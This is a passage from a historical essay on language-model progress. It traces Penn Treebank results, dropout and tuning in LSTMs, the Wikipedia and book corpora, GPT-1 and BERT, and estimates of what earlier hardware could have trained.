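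Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, tested the idea on other news text and on recorded meetings. They trained a network on 800,000 words in about six hours. They quote Bengio's figure of 113 days for a basic version of his model on similar data, though a shortcut had cut his time to 26 hours. They also disputed the popular belief that "more data is all we need" in language modelling. On the meetings, their network trained on 5.4 million words helped a speech recogniser about as much as counts from more than 1.3 billion words, with 24.2 per cent of words wrong against 24.5. The smaller set resembled the test recordings more closely, which explains part of this result, but counts from the same 5.4 million words did worse, at 25.7 per cent.

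On the treebank, Mikolov's recurrent network had a perplexity of 124.7. Mikolov and Zweig then lowered this to 110.3 by giving the network an extra input that summarised the topic of the preceding text, and to 72.9 by averaging the predictions of many different models.

Overfitting was rarely a problem at this stage. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2010 that their networks did not overtrain much even with very large hidden layers, and that penalising large weights made no significant difference. Their networks had one layer and a simple form of memory, and were trained on up to 6.4 million words. Overfitting became the main problem when people applied more powerful networks to the treebank's 930,000 words.

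### Dropout, and where to put it

Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, trained two-layer networks of LSTM cells, which have a protected memory and had done well on TIMIT. Without regularisation, the best network had only 200 neurons per layer, and larger ones overfitted. Its perplexity was 114.5, worse than the 110.3 that Mikolov and Zweig achieved with a simpler network.

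Dropout, introduced in 2012, was already the standard way to reduce memorisation in networks without recurrent connections. At each training step, it sets the outputs of a random share of the neurons, often half, to zero and scales up the rest to keep the total about the same. After training, the network uses all its neurons. A network can memorise a sentence by having a few neurons respond to exactly that combination of words, but this stops working if any of those neurons may be switched off the next time the sentence appears. Features shared by many neurons and useful for many sentences are less affected.

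The obvious way to apply dropout to a recurrent network destroys its memory. If the program drops half the memory values at every word, a given value has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten words. If it drops only a fifth, the chance of surviving 35 words is about one in 2,500. Researchers who tried this in 2013 concluded that dropout and recurrence did not work together, because the recurrence amplified the noise.

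Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections that run upwards, from the input word to the first layer, from one layer to the next, and from the last layer to the output. They did not apply it to the connections that carry memory from one word to the next. Information from an early word therefore passes through dropout one more time than there are layers, or three times in a two-layer network, whether it travels two words or thirty. Vu Pham and colleagues had independently found the same method in 2013 for handwriting recognition.

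With dropout, a network of 650 neurons per layer reached 82.7 and one of 1,500 reached 78.4. A separate experiment on 93,000 Icelandic speech recordings shows the effect on memorising directly. Dropout lowered the network's accuracy on its training recordings from 71.6 to 69.4 per cent and raised its accuracy on new ones from 68.9 to 70.5 per cent.

Averaging the predictions of ten small unregularised networks gave a perplexity of 80.0, close to the 78.4 of one large network with dropout. The two approaches used similar amounts of compute, since each small network took two to three hours to train on a graphics card and the large one took a day. Dropout's advantage was that it could be combined with averaging, and ten large networks with dropout reached 69.5. A single network with dropout still did worse than Mikolov and Zweig's 2012 combination of models.

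### Regularising the memory too

The success of this recipe persuaded many people that recurrent connections had to go without regularisation. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) challenged this. Its method chooses which neurons to drop once per sequence, so a neuron that is off stays off for every word and the others carry their memory undisturbed. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) looked for a way to drop parts of the recurrent computation while leaving the long-term memory intact. *Zoneout* (2016) keeps some memory values at their previous state instead of setting them to zero. It lowered perplexity only from Zaremba and colleagues' 78.4 to 77.4, and it wasn't competitive without dropout on the upward connections.

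Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, applied dropout to weights instead of neurons. At each training step they set to zero half of the weights that carry the hidden state from one word to the next, and kept those same weights at zero for the whole step. This left the LSTM's equations unchanged, so they could use NVIDIA's ready-made LSTM software, which can be many times faster than a simple implementation.

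Merity and colleagues also got more use out of the small corpus by randomly varying the length of the text windows on which they trained their recurrent network. The error signal can't travel back past the start of a window. If every window has ten words and the windows always start in the same places, one word in ten never gets any error signal through the recurrent connections, however often the program repeats the text. Together with several other forms of regularisation, varying the windows gave a perplexity of 57.3, or 52.8 with a cache. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) improved the record again by letting the network keep learning from the test text as it read, a technique Mikolov and colleagues had already used in 2010.

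### A standard LSTM against newer designs

During these years people also proposed new kinds of recurrent network, each with a better score than the last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the scores depended on how carefully people had chosen settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout in each place. They tuned the settings of three designs in the same way. The first was the standard LSTM. The second was the recurrent highway network, which updates its memory several times per word. The third was a cell that a program had designed by trying thousands of candidates and scoring them on this same dataset.

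An automatic tuner chose the settings by repeatedly training a network, measuring its validation score, and using the results so far to pick the next settings to try.

| Design | Best score in earlier papers | Tuned, 10 million weights | Tuned, 24 million weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Machine-designed cell | 62.4 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

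The LSTM, the oldest design, did best. Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is larger than the variation from random starting weights and limited test data, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the machine-designed cell is probably real, though small. They concede that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less room for improvement. On a larger dataset of Wikipedia text that the networks read character by character, the LSTM and the highway network were practically level.

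Here are the main treebank results in order of date. All of them are for single models trained on the treebank alone.

| Year reported | Model | Test perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Three-word counts, simple smoothing (older method) | 165.2 |
| 2012 | Five-word counts, Kneser-Ney smoothing (older method) | 141.2 |
| 2012 | Mikolov: recurrent network | 124.7 |
| 2012 | Mikolov and Zweig: recurrent network with topic input | 110.3 |
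| 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues: small LSTM, no dropout | 114.5 |
| 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues: large LSTM, dropout | 78.4 |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network, as published | 65.4 |
| 2016 | Machine-designed cell, as published | 62.4 |
| 2017 | Melis and colleagues: tuned LSTM | 58.3 |
| 2017 | Merity and colleagues: LSTM with dropped weights | 57.3 |

### Ideas or a search for settings?

The LSTM's perplexity fell from 78.4 in 2014 to 58.3 in 2017 on the same text, so the improvement can't have come from the data. A result from 2016 helps to separate the causes. Hakan Inan and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with dropout on its recurrent connections, and used the same table of numbers to represent words at the input and the output, which saves many weights. Their model scored 69.0 with 28 million weights. Melis and colleagues' two-layer LSTM used both techniques and scored 59.6 with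 24 million weights.

The two new ideas therefore improved the score by about 9 points, and the step from Inan's network to Melis's improved it by another 9. Tuning explains only part of the second gain, because Melis and colleagues also added connections that skip layers and used a different rule for adjusting the weights. But the settings clearly mattered. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the treebank's training text, their large one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the settings tuned for the treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2.

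Finding good settings this way takes a lot of compute. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. (Trying every combination of five values for each of six settings would take 5⁶ = 15,625 trials. Melis and colleagues say nearly 8,000, which seems to be 6⁵.) If each trial took a day on a graphics card, as training Zaremba and colleagues' large network did, 1,500 trials would take about four years on one card.

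But Merity and colleagues did slightly better by trial and error, without automatic search. Knowing where to look can replace a good deal of compute, so I think the shortage of ideas mattered most, with the compute needed for searching a close second. Without that searching, researchers also credited the new designs with gains that an LSTM could have matched, and some spent years improving the wrong part.

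### What a 1990s computer could have trained

The LSTM dates from 1997, and the table estimates how much of this work someone could have done then. It covers four networks on a computer that does 100 million operations a second. Each training word takes about six operations for every weight the network multiplies, as in Nielsen's digit network.

| Network | Passes through the text | Operations | Training time | Perplexity |
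| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, 200 neurons per layer, no dropout | 13 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 weeks | 114.5 |
| LSTM, 650 neurons per layer, dropout | 39 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 11 months | 82.7 |
| LSTM, 1,500 neurons per layer, dropout | 55 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 years | 78.4 |
| Merity and colleagues' LSTM | 750 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 32 years | 57.3 |

These times are optimistic. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train in 1998, which implies a speed closer to 10 million operations a second. At that speed, every time in the table would be ten times longer.

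Someone in the late 1990s could therefore have beaten the best counting methods with a small LSTM, after three weeks to seven months of computing. Dropout helps by making larger networks worth training, and even the medium-sized one would have needed about a year at best. Someone who invented dropout in 1997 would have seen only a small part of its benefit on this task, which may be one reason why nobody pursued it then.

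### Parsing as translation

The treebank's own task, parsing, took a similar path. For decades the best parsers were complicated programs that specialists had built for the purpose. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, treated parsing as if it were translation. A tree is easy to write as a line of brackets and labels, so the sentence about the managers becomes something like

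(S (NP ) (VP (NP ) ) )

One recurrent network turns the sentence into lists of numbers, and a second writes out the brackets one symbol at a time. Nothing in the design is specific to grammar, so the networks have to learn from examples even that every opening bracket needs a closing one.

This plain version learned poorly from so few examples when trained on the treebank alone. Vinyals and colleagues then added attention, which lets the second network look back at particular words of the sentence while it writes. Attention made up for much of the shortage of data, and the network matched the standard parsers after training on the same small set of hand-annotated sentences.

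They also ran existing parsers over millions of ordinary sentences and trained the network on the output, which gave the best results anyone had reported on the treebank's test. Nobody was going to produce such a corpus by hand, since annotators working at 750 words an hour would need about 33,000 hours to correct a million sentences of 25 words each. The machine-made trees contain mistakes and no grammatical knowledge that the older parsers lacked, but they give the network practice on many more words and sentences. Unlike the deformed digits of MNIST, the sentences were new, so this result supports the view that the treebank was too small. The parser was also fast, processing over a hundred sentences a second on an ordinary processor.

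Later researchers kept the approach and improved its parts. *Discontinuous Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2021) replaces the recurrent networks with transformers. It also cites several studies in which such parsers became more accurate when fixed rules determined where the network applied attention.

### More text than the treebank holds

Next-word prediction has the same limit. Mikolov measured how perplexity changed with the amount of training text, but he used a different set of news stories, so the numbers aren't comparable with the treebank's. He averaged the network's predictions with those of the counting model.

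| Training text | Counting model alone | Counting model plus recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 223,000 words | 415 | 333 |
| 36 million words | 212 | 133 |

Adding the network cut perplexity by 20 per cent on the small text, while using 160 times as much text cut it by 49 per cent without any network. On the larger text, the network cut perplexity by 37 per cent, so more text also made the better method more effective. By that measure, the amount of data was the main limit for anyone who trained only on the treebank.

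Newspapers were printing more text every day, but researchers lacked the compute to train on it. Mikolov and colleagues stopped at 6.4 million words in 2010 because their most complex networks already took several weeks to train. The hidden layer also had to grow with the text. If it stayed small, the network's advantage over models based on word counts seemed to vanish as the data increased.

Large language models pretrained on outside text have since scored far better on the treebank than any network trained on it alone. But the test stories are published newspaper articles, and the standard version of the treebank, including the test portion, was free to download from Mikolov's web page. A model trained on text from the web may therefore have seen the test stories during training. A very low perplexity would then partly measure memorisation, the problem dropout was meant to prevent. It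 is still believable that outside text helps, because Mikolov's experiment points the same way, but a fair estimate of how much would need news stories written after the model's training text was collected.

Researchers still used the treebank heavily in 2021, according to Koch and colleagues' count of papers. It has aged badly as a test of next-word prediction, with its 10,000-word vocabulary and missing punctuation. By 2017 both Melis's and Merity's groups were also reporting results on WikiText-2, which keeps capitals, numbers and punctuation. Parsing has lasted better as a research problem. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026) still treats parsing as translation, but starts from networks already trained on other text.

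## Wikipedia and digitised books: finding a task for unlabelled text

Wikipedia and digitised books contain billions of words but no grammatical annotation, whereas the Penn Treebank is small and carefully annotated. Wikipedia dates from 2001, and Project Gutenberg, a collection of digitised books, from 1971. A network can learn from unannotated text through a self-supervised objective, a training task whose correct answers come from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1, trained this way on books, and Google's BERT, trained this way on books and Wikipedia, beat more specialised systems on a wide range of language tests.

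### When the text became available

"Available" can mean that a collection of text has been written, that it has been digitised, that a computer can read it as characters rather than page images, that it has been gathered into one file, or that outside researchers can legally and practically download it. These events can be more than a century apart.

| Collection | Written | Digitised | Readable as characters | In one file | Open to researchers |
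| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | From 2001 | As written | As written | By 2006 | By 2006, in bulk |
| Project Gutenberg | Mostly around 1900 | From 1971 | From 1971 | 2018 | From 1971, book by book |
| Harvard's share of Google's scans | Mostly 1820–1920 | From 2006 | After scanning, by software | 2025 | 2025 |
| BookCorpus | By 2014 | As written | As written | 2015 | 2015, since withdrawn |

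Wikipedia is the simplest case, because its editors type straight into a computer. *Mining meaning from Wikipedia* (Medelyan, Milne and colleagues, 2008) surveyed the research on it up to mid-2008. The English version then had about 1.8 million proper articles, and its text, with markup, came to 18 gigabytes. Wikipedia released all its content as free bulk files every few days or weeks.

Volunteers upload out-of-copyright books to Project Gutenberg. Gerlach and Font-Clos (2018), in *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language*, counted 55,905 books and more than 3 billion words, with 81 per cent of the books in English. The website makes it easy to find and download one book, or hundreds with patience, but researchers had no agreed version of the whole library until Gerlach and Font-Clos published a program that fetches and cleans it with a single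 command.

Google began scanning library books in 2004, and Harvard's library joined in 2006. A scan is a photograph, so software has to recognise the letters before a program can use the text. In 2010 Google released counts of words and of phrases up to five words long from several million books, but not the books themselves, and nobody can recover a paragraph from such counts. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) published the text of 983,004 of Harvard's volumes, which contain 242 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Harvard first had to retrieve the scanned books from Google. Most weren't ready to download, so the team had to request each one's conversion, and retrieving the collection took at least 15 days.

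BookCorpus, the collection that trained GPT-1, had a much shorter history, which Bandy and Vincent reconstructed in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books, opened in 2008. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology copied its free English books of at least 20,000 words and released the collection in 2015. They wanted to match scenes in films with passages in the books the films were based on. They reported 11,038 books and 985 million words, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books among the files. Romance made up 26 per cent of the collection.

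GPT-1's lag is three years if it starts with BookCorpus, close to the average that Wissner-Gross found for his six breakthroughs. BERT's lag is 17 years if it starts with Wikipedia's founding, or 12 if it starts in 2006, when Wikipedia's bulk files were certainly in use. The two networks appeared within months of each other and used nearly the same method, so the difference in lag comes almost entirely from the choice of dataset.

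### Links and labels

The first researchers to work on Wikipedia were more interested in its structure than its sentences. Editors had connected the articles with about 62 million links, and each link in effect labels a word with its meaning. In the article on the racing team McLaren, one "Kiwi" links to the article on New Zealanders and another to the article on the bird. Programs could use such links to learn to distinguish the two senses, without anyone being paid to annotate text.

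In a popular test, programs scored how closely two words are related, such as "doctor" and "hospital", and their scores were compared with people's. On a list of 353 word pairs, the best earlier method had a correlation of 0.56 with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement. A program that combined distances through Wikipedia's categories with a hand-built dictionary called WordNet reached 0.62 on part of the list. WordNet alone did badly on pairs like "jaguar" and "stock", because it used the farm-animal sense of "stock".

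Another method, Explicit Semantic Analysis, represented any phrase as a weighted list of the articles it resembled. The list for "Bank of Amazon" included the Amazon River, the rainforest and Amazon.com. Two phrases counted as related if their lists were similar. David Milne and Ian Witten's measure, which *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) explains, compared articles by the links they shared, without using their text.

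These methods hardly needed more text. Simone Paolo Ponzetto and Michael Strube ran their measure on copies of Wikipedia from February 2006, September 2006 and May 2007 and found no improvement as Wikipedia grew, probably because the new articles were unrelated to the test words. Researchers in the field also didn't expect much from plain text. Medelyan and colleagues wrote that statistics could not fully reproduce people's understanding of language "no matter how much data they are based upon".

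Project Gutenberg has a similar history. From the 1990s, physicists and linguists used its books to study how vocabulary grows with text length and how often each word occurs. Gerlach and Font-Clos complain that most studies used no more than 20 of its more than 50,000 books, and that virtually all included *Moby Dick*. Twenty books were enough to measure a statistical law, so researchers had little reason to collect the rest.

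### A prize for predicting Wikipedia

In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter offered money to anyone who could shrink a file of 100 million characters from Wikipedia without losing any of it. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, a program has to find regularities in a text to compress it, so one that compressed an encyclopedia extremely well would have to understand a good deal of it.

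Compression and prediction are nearly the same task. If a program gives the next character a probability *p*, it can store that character in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A character with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes four. The average number of bits per character therefore measures how well the program predicts, much like perplexity. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the prize's winners were predicting the next token in 2006, long before it became fashionable.

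The prize didn't lead to large neural networks, partly because of its rules. Entrants have limited memory and time, and according to Fraser's *The Hutter Prize* (2026), they may not use graphics cards. An early entry that ran in half an hour failed because it took 1,650 megabytes of memory. The size of the decompressing program also counts towards the total. A network with 5 million weights, stored in the usual four bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, more than the whole winning entry of 2007, which came to 16.5 megabytes. Winning programs avoid storing weights by learning as they compress, and the decompressor repeats the same learning on the text it has recovered so far. All of that learning has to fit into a few hours on an ordinary processor.

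Progress was slow as a result. The total fell by 17 per cent in more than eleven years, from 18.3 megabytes before the prize to 15.3 in November 2017. In 2020 Hutter switched the prize to a file ten times as large and raised the fund to 500,000 euros. Winners have so far collected 29,945 euros of it.

### A character-level network on eight graphics cards

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) applied a recurrent neural network to the same task without the contest's limits. The network read text one character at a time and predicted the next character from an alphabet of 86. They trained it on about 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, and separately on newspaper articles and machine learning papers, for five days each on eight high-end graphics cards.

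The network worked only because of two ideas. The first was a training method that also accounts for how the slopes change, which lets the network learn over hundreds of steps without the error signal fading. The second was to make the weights that update the network's memory depend on the current character. After "fix" or "break", for example, the memory might represent "this could be the start of a verb", which strongly suggests "ing" only in combination with the letter "i".

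In 2011, the network scored 1.60 bits per character on new Wikipedia text, which is about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely characters. The best comparable method without neural networks did slightly worse, at 1.66. But PAQ, a version of the program that had won a hobbyists' contest called the Hutter Prize in 2007, did better, at 1.51, even with its built-in English dictionary disabled. PAQ also used far less hardware, taking about nine hours on one desktop processor to compress the prize's file.

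The network did learn things that the others couldn't. It closed brackets it had opened 30 characters earlier, and it invented plausible words such as "cryptoliation". Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", followed by text that made less sense.

Sutskever and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same design on more than a gigabyte of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text as before. This repeat is the most useful experiment for the question of scarcity.

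| Wikipedia training text | Bits per character on training text | Bits per character on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 100 MB | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Over 1 GB | 1.54 | 1.55 |

Training on ten times as much text improved the score by only 0.05 bits, and by 0.01 bits on the newspaper articles. With a gigabyte of text, the training and test scores were almost equal, so there was little overfitting left for more text to reduce. The rest of Wikipedia could have improved this network's score by only another 0.01 bits or so. Changing the design helped more, since character-dependent weights improved the score on the machine learning papers by 0.09 bits with about the same number of weights.

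A bigger network could have used the extra text. This one had 4.9 million weights, and its makers thought it was arguably the largest ever trained. They speculated that brute force alone might be enough with "millions of units and billions of connections", though this would take considerably more computing power. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later made GPT-1 with three other people.

Wikipedia became a standard test for word prediction only in 2016, when Stephen Merity and others released WikiText-2 and the much larger WikiText-103. WikiText-103 has 103 million words of training text, over a hundred times as many as the Penn Treebank. Anyone could have extracted a sample of that size from Wikipedia in 2008, but few people then had a model that could have made good use of it.

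### Predicting the next word or a missing one

For years, researchers used next-word prediction to make speech recognisers and translation programs more accurate by helping them choose likely sentences. GPT-1 and BERT instead used word prediction as pretraining.

Take the sentence "The librarian put the book back because it was torn." Next-word prediction works like this:

1. The network receives "The librarian put the" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose "book" gets 1/4.
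2. The program looks up the word that really came next, which was "book". The cost is log₂(4) = 2 bits, as in the compression contest.
3. Backpropagation changes the weights slightly so that "book" would get a higher probability next time.
4. The same happens at every other position, from "The" to "was", so a sentence of ten words gives nine exercises.

Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answers. Some of the exercises are hard. Predicting "torn", for example, requires identifying "it" as the book and some knowledge of what happens to books in libraries.

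BERT is trained on a slightly different exercise, masked-word prediction. The program hides about 15 per cent of the words at random and the network fills them in. Given "The librarian put the ___ back because it was torn", the network can now use the words after the gap, such as "torn", which rules out "kettle". If the probability of "book" rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. However, each pass through a text provides far fewer exercises.

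The word has to be hidden because, if every word could draw on both its neighbours, information about a word would return after two layers to the position that is supposed to predict it. Earlier networks avoided this by training one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joining their outputs at the end, according to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021). Hiding the word lets a single network use both sides in every layer.

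Both exercises built on earlier work. Next-word prediction was decades old, and *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (2017) describes a 2016 network that had already learned to represent a word's context from both sides. By 2017 most researchers also started from lists of numbers for single words, pretrained on plain text, but few reused a whole pretrained network. Dai and Le had done so in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They trained an LSTM either to predict the next word or to read a passage and reproduce it, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for tasks such as classifying film reviews. The pretrained LSTMs trained more steadily and did better on new examples.

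### Attention and parallel hardware

GPT-1 and BERT are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) traces the transformer's main component, attention, to 2014 work by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues. Researchers had nearly always added attention to a recurrent network, as Vinyals and colleagues did in their parser, but the transformer removed the recurrence.

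Attention lets each word collect information from other words. The network multiplies each word's numbers by trained weights to get three new lists, which are a query (what this word is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). To update the word "it" in the librarian sentence, the network does the following:

1. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each earlier word, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score.
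2. It turns the scores *s* into weights that add up to 1, using *e*^*s* divided by the sum of all the *e*^*s*.
3. It adds up the values of the words, each multiplied by its weight.

Here is an invented example with three of the earlier words, where the query of "it" is (1, 2):

| Earlier word | Key | Score | *e*^score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| librarian | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
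| book | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |
| back | (2, −1) | 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The new numbers for "it" therefore consist mostly of information from "book". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts it drily: "Attention does no more than weighted averaging." (A real transformer also scales the scores down before the second step, runs several such averages side by side, and adds numbers that mark each word's position, since an average takes no notice of order.)

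Attention connects "it" to "book" in one step, however many words lie between them, whereas a recurrent network has to carry the information through every word on the way. The bigger practical advantage of attention is that it makes better use of the hardware. A graphics card is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, which is possible only when none of them needs the result of another. In a recurrent network, the summary *h*₂ depends on *h*₁, and *h*₃ depends on *h*₂. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the machine has to compute them one by one, and then go back one by one in the backward sweep, so training time grows with the length of the passage no matter how many processors are available.

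A transformer can compute every position of a layer at once during training, because the whole training text is known in advance. GPT-1 trained on passages of 512 tokens. A recurrent layer would need 512 sequential steps for each passage, while GPT-1 needs twelve rounds, one for each of its layers. However, attention compares every position with every other, which makes 512 × 512, or about 262,000, pairs per layer (about half as many if each position is compared only with earlier ones). Doubling the length of the passage quadruples the number of pairs.

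Attention lets a parallel machine do more arithmetic in the same time, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount needed. In this sense, a better idea gave researchers more compute. Recurrent networks can partly compensate by processing many passages at once, as Sutskever and colleagues did with 300 passages on each card. But longer passages take up more of the card's memory, so fewer fit. The 2017 transformer set a new record in translation after as little as twelve hours on eight graphics cards.

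### GPT-1 and BERT

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the network now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It had twelve layers and about 117 million weights, 24 times as many as the character-level network of 2011. They trained it to predict the next word, making 100 passes through BookCorpus. They chose books because a book contains long stretches of connected text. Another pretrained network had used a collection of about the same size whose sentences had been shuffled, which destroyed any link from one paragraph to the next.

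The next stage was fine-tuning, or continuing to train the pretrained network on a small labelled dataset, usually for only three passes. For a multiple-choice question, the program joins the passage and question to each possible answer in turn, and the network scores each combined text. The network's architecture stays the same apart from a new output layer. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, including tests of school reading comprehension (59.0 per cent against 53.3) and of choosing the right ending for a story (86.5 against 77.6). It did worse than an earlier system on a dataset with only 2,490 labelled examples.

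Radford and colleagues also removed parts of the recipe to see what each contributed. The scores are averages over eight tasks.

| Network | Pretrained on BookCorpus? | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 74.7 |
| Transformer | No | 59.9 |
| One-layer LSTM with 2,048 units | Yes | 69.1 |

Pretraining raised the average score across eight tasks by 14.8 points, while using a transformer instead of an LSTM raised it by 5.6. The LSTM, a design from 1997, beat the transformer by 9 points when only the LSTM was pretrained. This is good evidence that the training task and the text mattered more than attention did. The average is a rough measure, though, because nearly half of the 14.8 points come from one task, judging how similar two sentences are, on which the transformer scored 30.9 without pretraining and 82.0 with it. Pretraining still helped on all eight tasks. The LSTM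 was also smaller and may have had less tuning, so a better one might have come closer to the transformer.

The network learned parts of other tasks from next-word prediction, before any fine-tuning. To test this on film reviews, the researchers added "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Its score on such tests rose steadily during pretraining.

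A few months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that predicting masked words worked even better. BERT raised the combined score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, from GPT-1's 72.8 to 80.5. It also set records on eleven tasks with only one extra output layer for each. Masking doesn't account for all of the improvement, because BERT trained on English Wikipedia as well as BookCorpus, and its largest version had about three times as many weights as GPT-1. Pretraining that version took about four days on Google's own neural-network chips.

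### What was missing in 2005, 2010 and 2015

Comparing the dates shows how late the other ingredients arrived. "Working version" means the version GPT-1 or BERT used.

| Ingredient | Early version | Working version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open text | Project Gutenberg, 1971; Wikipedia, 2001 | BookCorpus, 2015; Wikipedia, a recent copy |
| Next-word prediction | Shannon, 1940s | Neural networks, about 2001 |
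| Masked-word prediction | A related task, 2016 | BERT, 2018 |
| Reusing a whole network pretrained on text | Dai and Le, 2015 | GPT-1, 2018 |
| Attention | 2014, with recurrent networks | Transformer, 2017 |
| Fast parallel hardware | General programming for graphics cards, 2007 | Cards and special chips of 2016–18 |

In 2005, the main constraint was computing power. Neural language models existed, but training even the faster version of Bengio's on a text the size of BookCorpus would have taken more than three and a half years, and the network would have been far too small to learn much from it. Researchers also lacked several ideas and the software that later made graphics cards easy to use. A perfect collection of a billion words would have helped people who counted phrases and hardly anyone else.

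By 2010, hardware had improved but was still the main shortage. Mikolov's recurrent network would have needed about ten months to train on the same billion words. The 2011 character-level experiment is more direct evidence, because it varied the amount of text and showed that the network couldn't use more. The second shortage was of ideas. The people who built these networks judged them on how well they predicted text, and nobody had yet shown that a network trained on prediction would be a good starting point for answering questions.

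The year 2015 is harder to judge. Text was the smallest obstacle, as in the other two years. BookCorpus existed, graphics cards were much faster, and Dai and Le had published most of the recipe. Judging by GPT-1's comparison, an LSTM would have been good enough. But in 2018 Radford and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which training task worked best, since language modelling, translation and others each did best on different tests, and that there was no agreement on how to transfer what a network had learned. So the missing piece in 2015 was most likely confidence in the idea of using a large amount of compute on a general task with no immediate use, then reusing the result everywhere.

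### Were the books ever really available?

Those who think progress is limited by the availability of data can reasonably argue that digitised books weren't an early dataset, because the text existed in libraries but researchers couldn't get it. Google had scanned millions of books, but it kept the scans private and gave the public phrase counts. Harvard's part of the scans came out in 2025, seven years after GPT-1, under a licence that forbids commercial use.

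The transcriptions are imperfect too. Harvard's volumes average 88 out of 100 on Google's own quality measure. Page numbers and chapter headings turn up in the middle of sentences, and tables come out as nonsense. Cargnelutti and colleagues cleaned 860,000 volumes in about five days on one Apple chip, using a small classifier that learned from lines of text labelled by a large language model. Nobody could have done it this way before such models existed, so in this case a method helped to make the data usable.

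The breakthroughs of 2018 didn't need the locked book scans, because Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia were open and held enough text. Gutenberg has 3 billion words, three times as many as there were in BookCorpus, even counting the duplicates in BookCorpus, and its text needs no scanning software. Wikipedia came to 18 gigabytes in 2008. If two thirds of that was markup and other clutter, the rest would still have been about the size of BookCorpus. GPT-1 needed no more text than BookCorpus, even though that collection was heavy in romance and fantasy and included 98 empty files and thousands of duplicates.

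Two parts of the objection still hold. The first is that Gutenberg's books are mostly a century old, and a network trained only on them might have struggled with tests about modern life. Wikipedia doesn't have that weakness, though its articles are shorter than books. The second, more serious part is permission. Many files in BookCorpus contain notices that forbid copying, and one Smashwords author told a reporter that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". The researchers who built the collection copied the books without asking, so one could say that BookCorpus became available when somebody was willing to do that. Such copying was possible from about 2008, when Smashwords opened, although the site had only 140 books at the start.

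### Their share of recent training text

Wikipedia and books have since become a small part of what large language models train on. About 3 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came from Wikipedia, 16 per cent from two book collections, and nearly all the rest from the web. Wikipedia made up less than 1 per cent of the text OpenAI had gathered, but the company valued it enough to train on it more than three times. For Meta's first LLaMA model (2023), 4.5 per cent came from Wikipedia and another 4.5 per cent from books, including Project Gutenberg.

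The companies that train the largest models now rarely publish how much of their training text comes from each source. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on over 15 trillion tokens but did not break down the total by source. All 242 billion tokens of Harvard's books would be about 1.6 per cent of that total. English Wikipedia, at the 3 billion tokens used for GPT-3, would be 0.02 per cent unless Meta repeated it during training.

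## Modern methods on old data and old budgets

Much of the text used to train GPT-1 and BERT existed years before the models did, but the dates alone don't show whether anyone could have trained them sooner. Karpathy could settle that kind of question for a 1989 digit-recognition network by retraining it on a laptop. For speech and text, part of the answer has to come from calculating how long an earlier year's computers would have needed to train a later network, assuming researchers already had the complete method.

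### The cost of later networks on earlier machines

Take the three-layer speech network of Graves and colleagues, which reached a phone error rate of 18.6 per cent on TIMIT in 2013.

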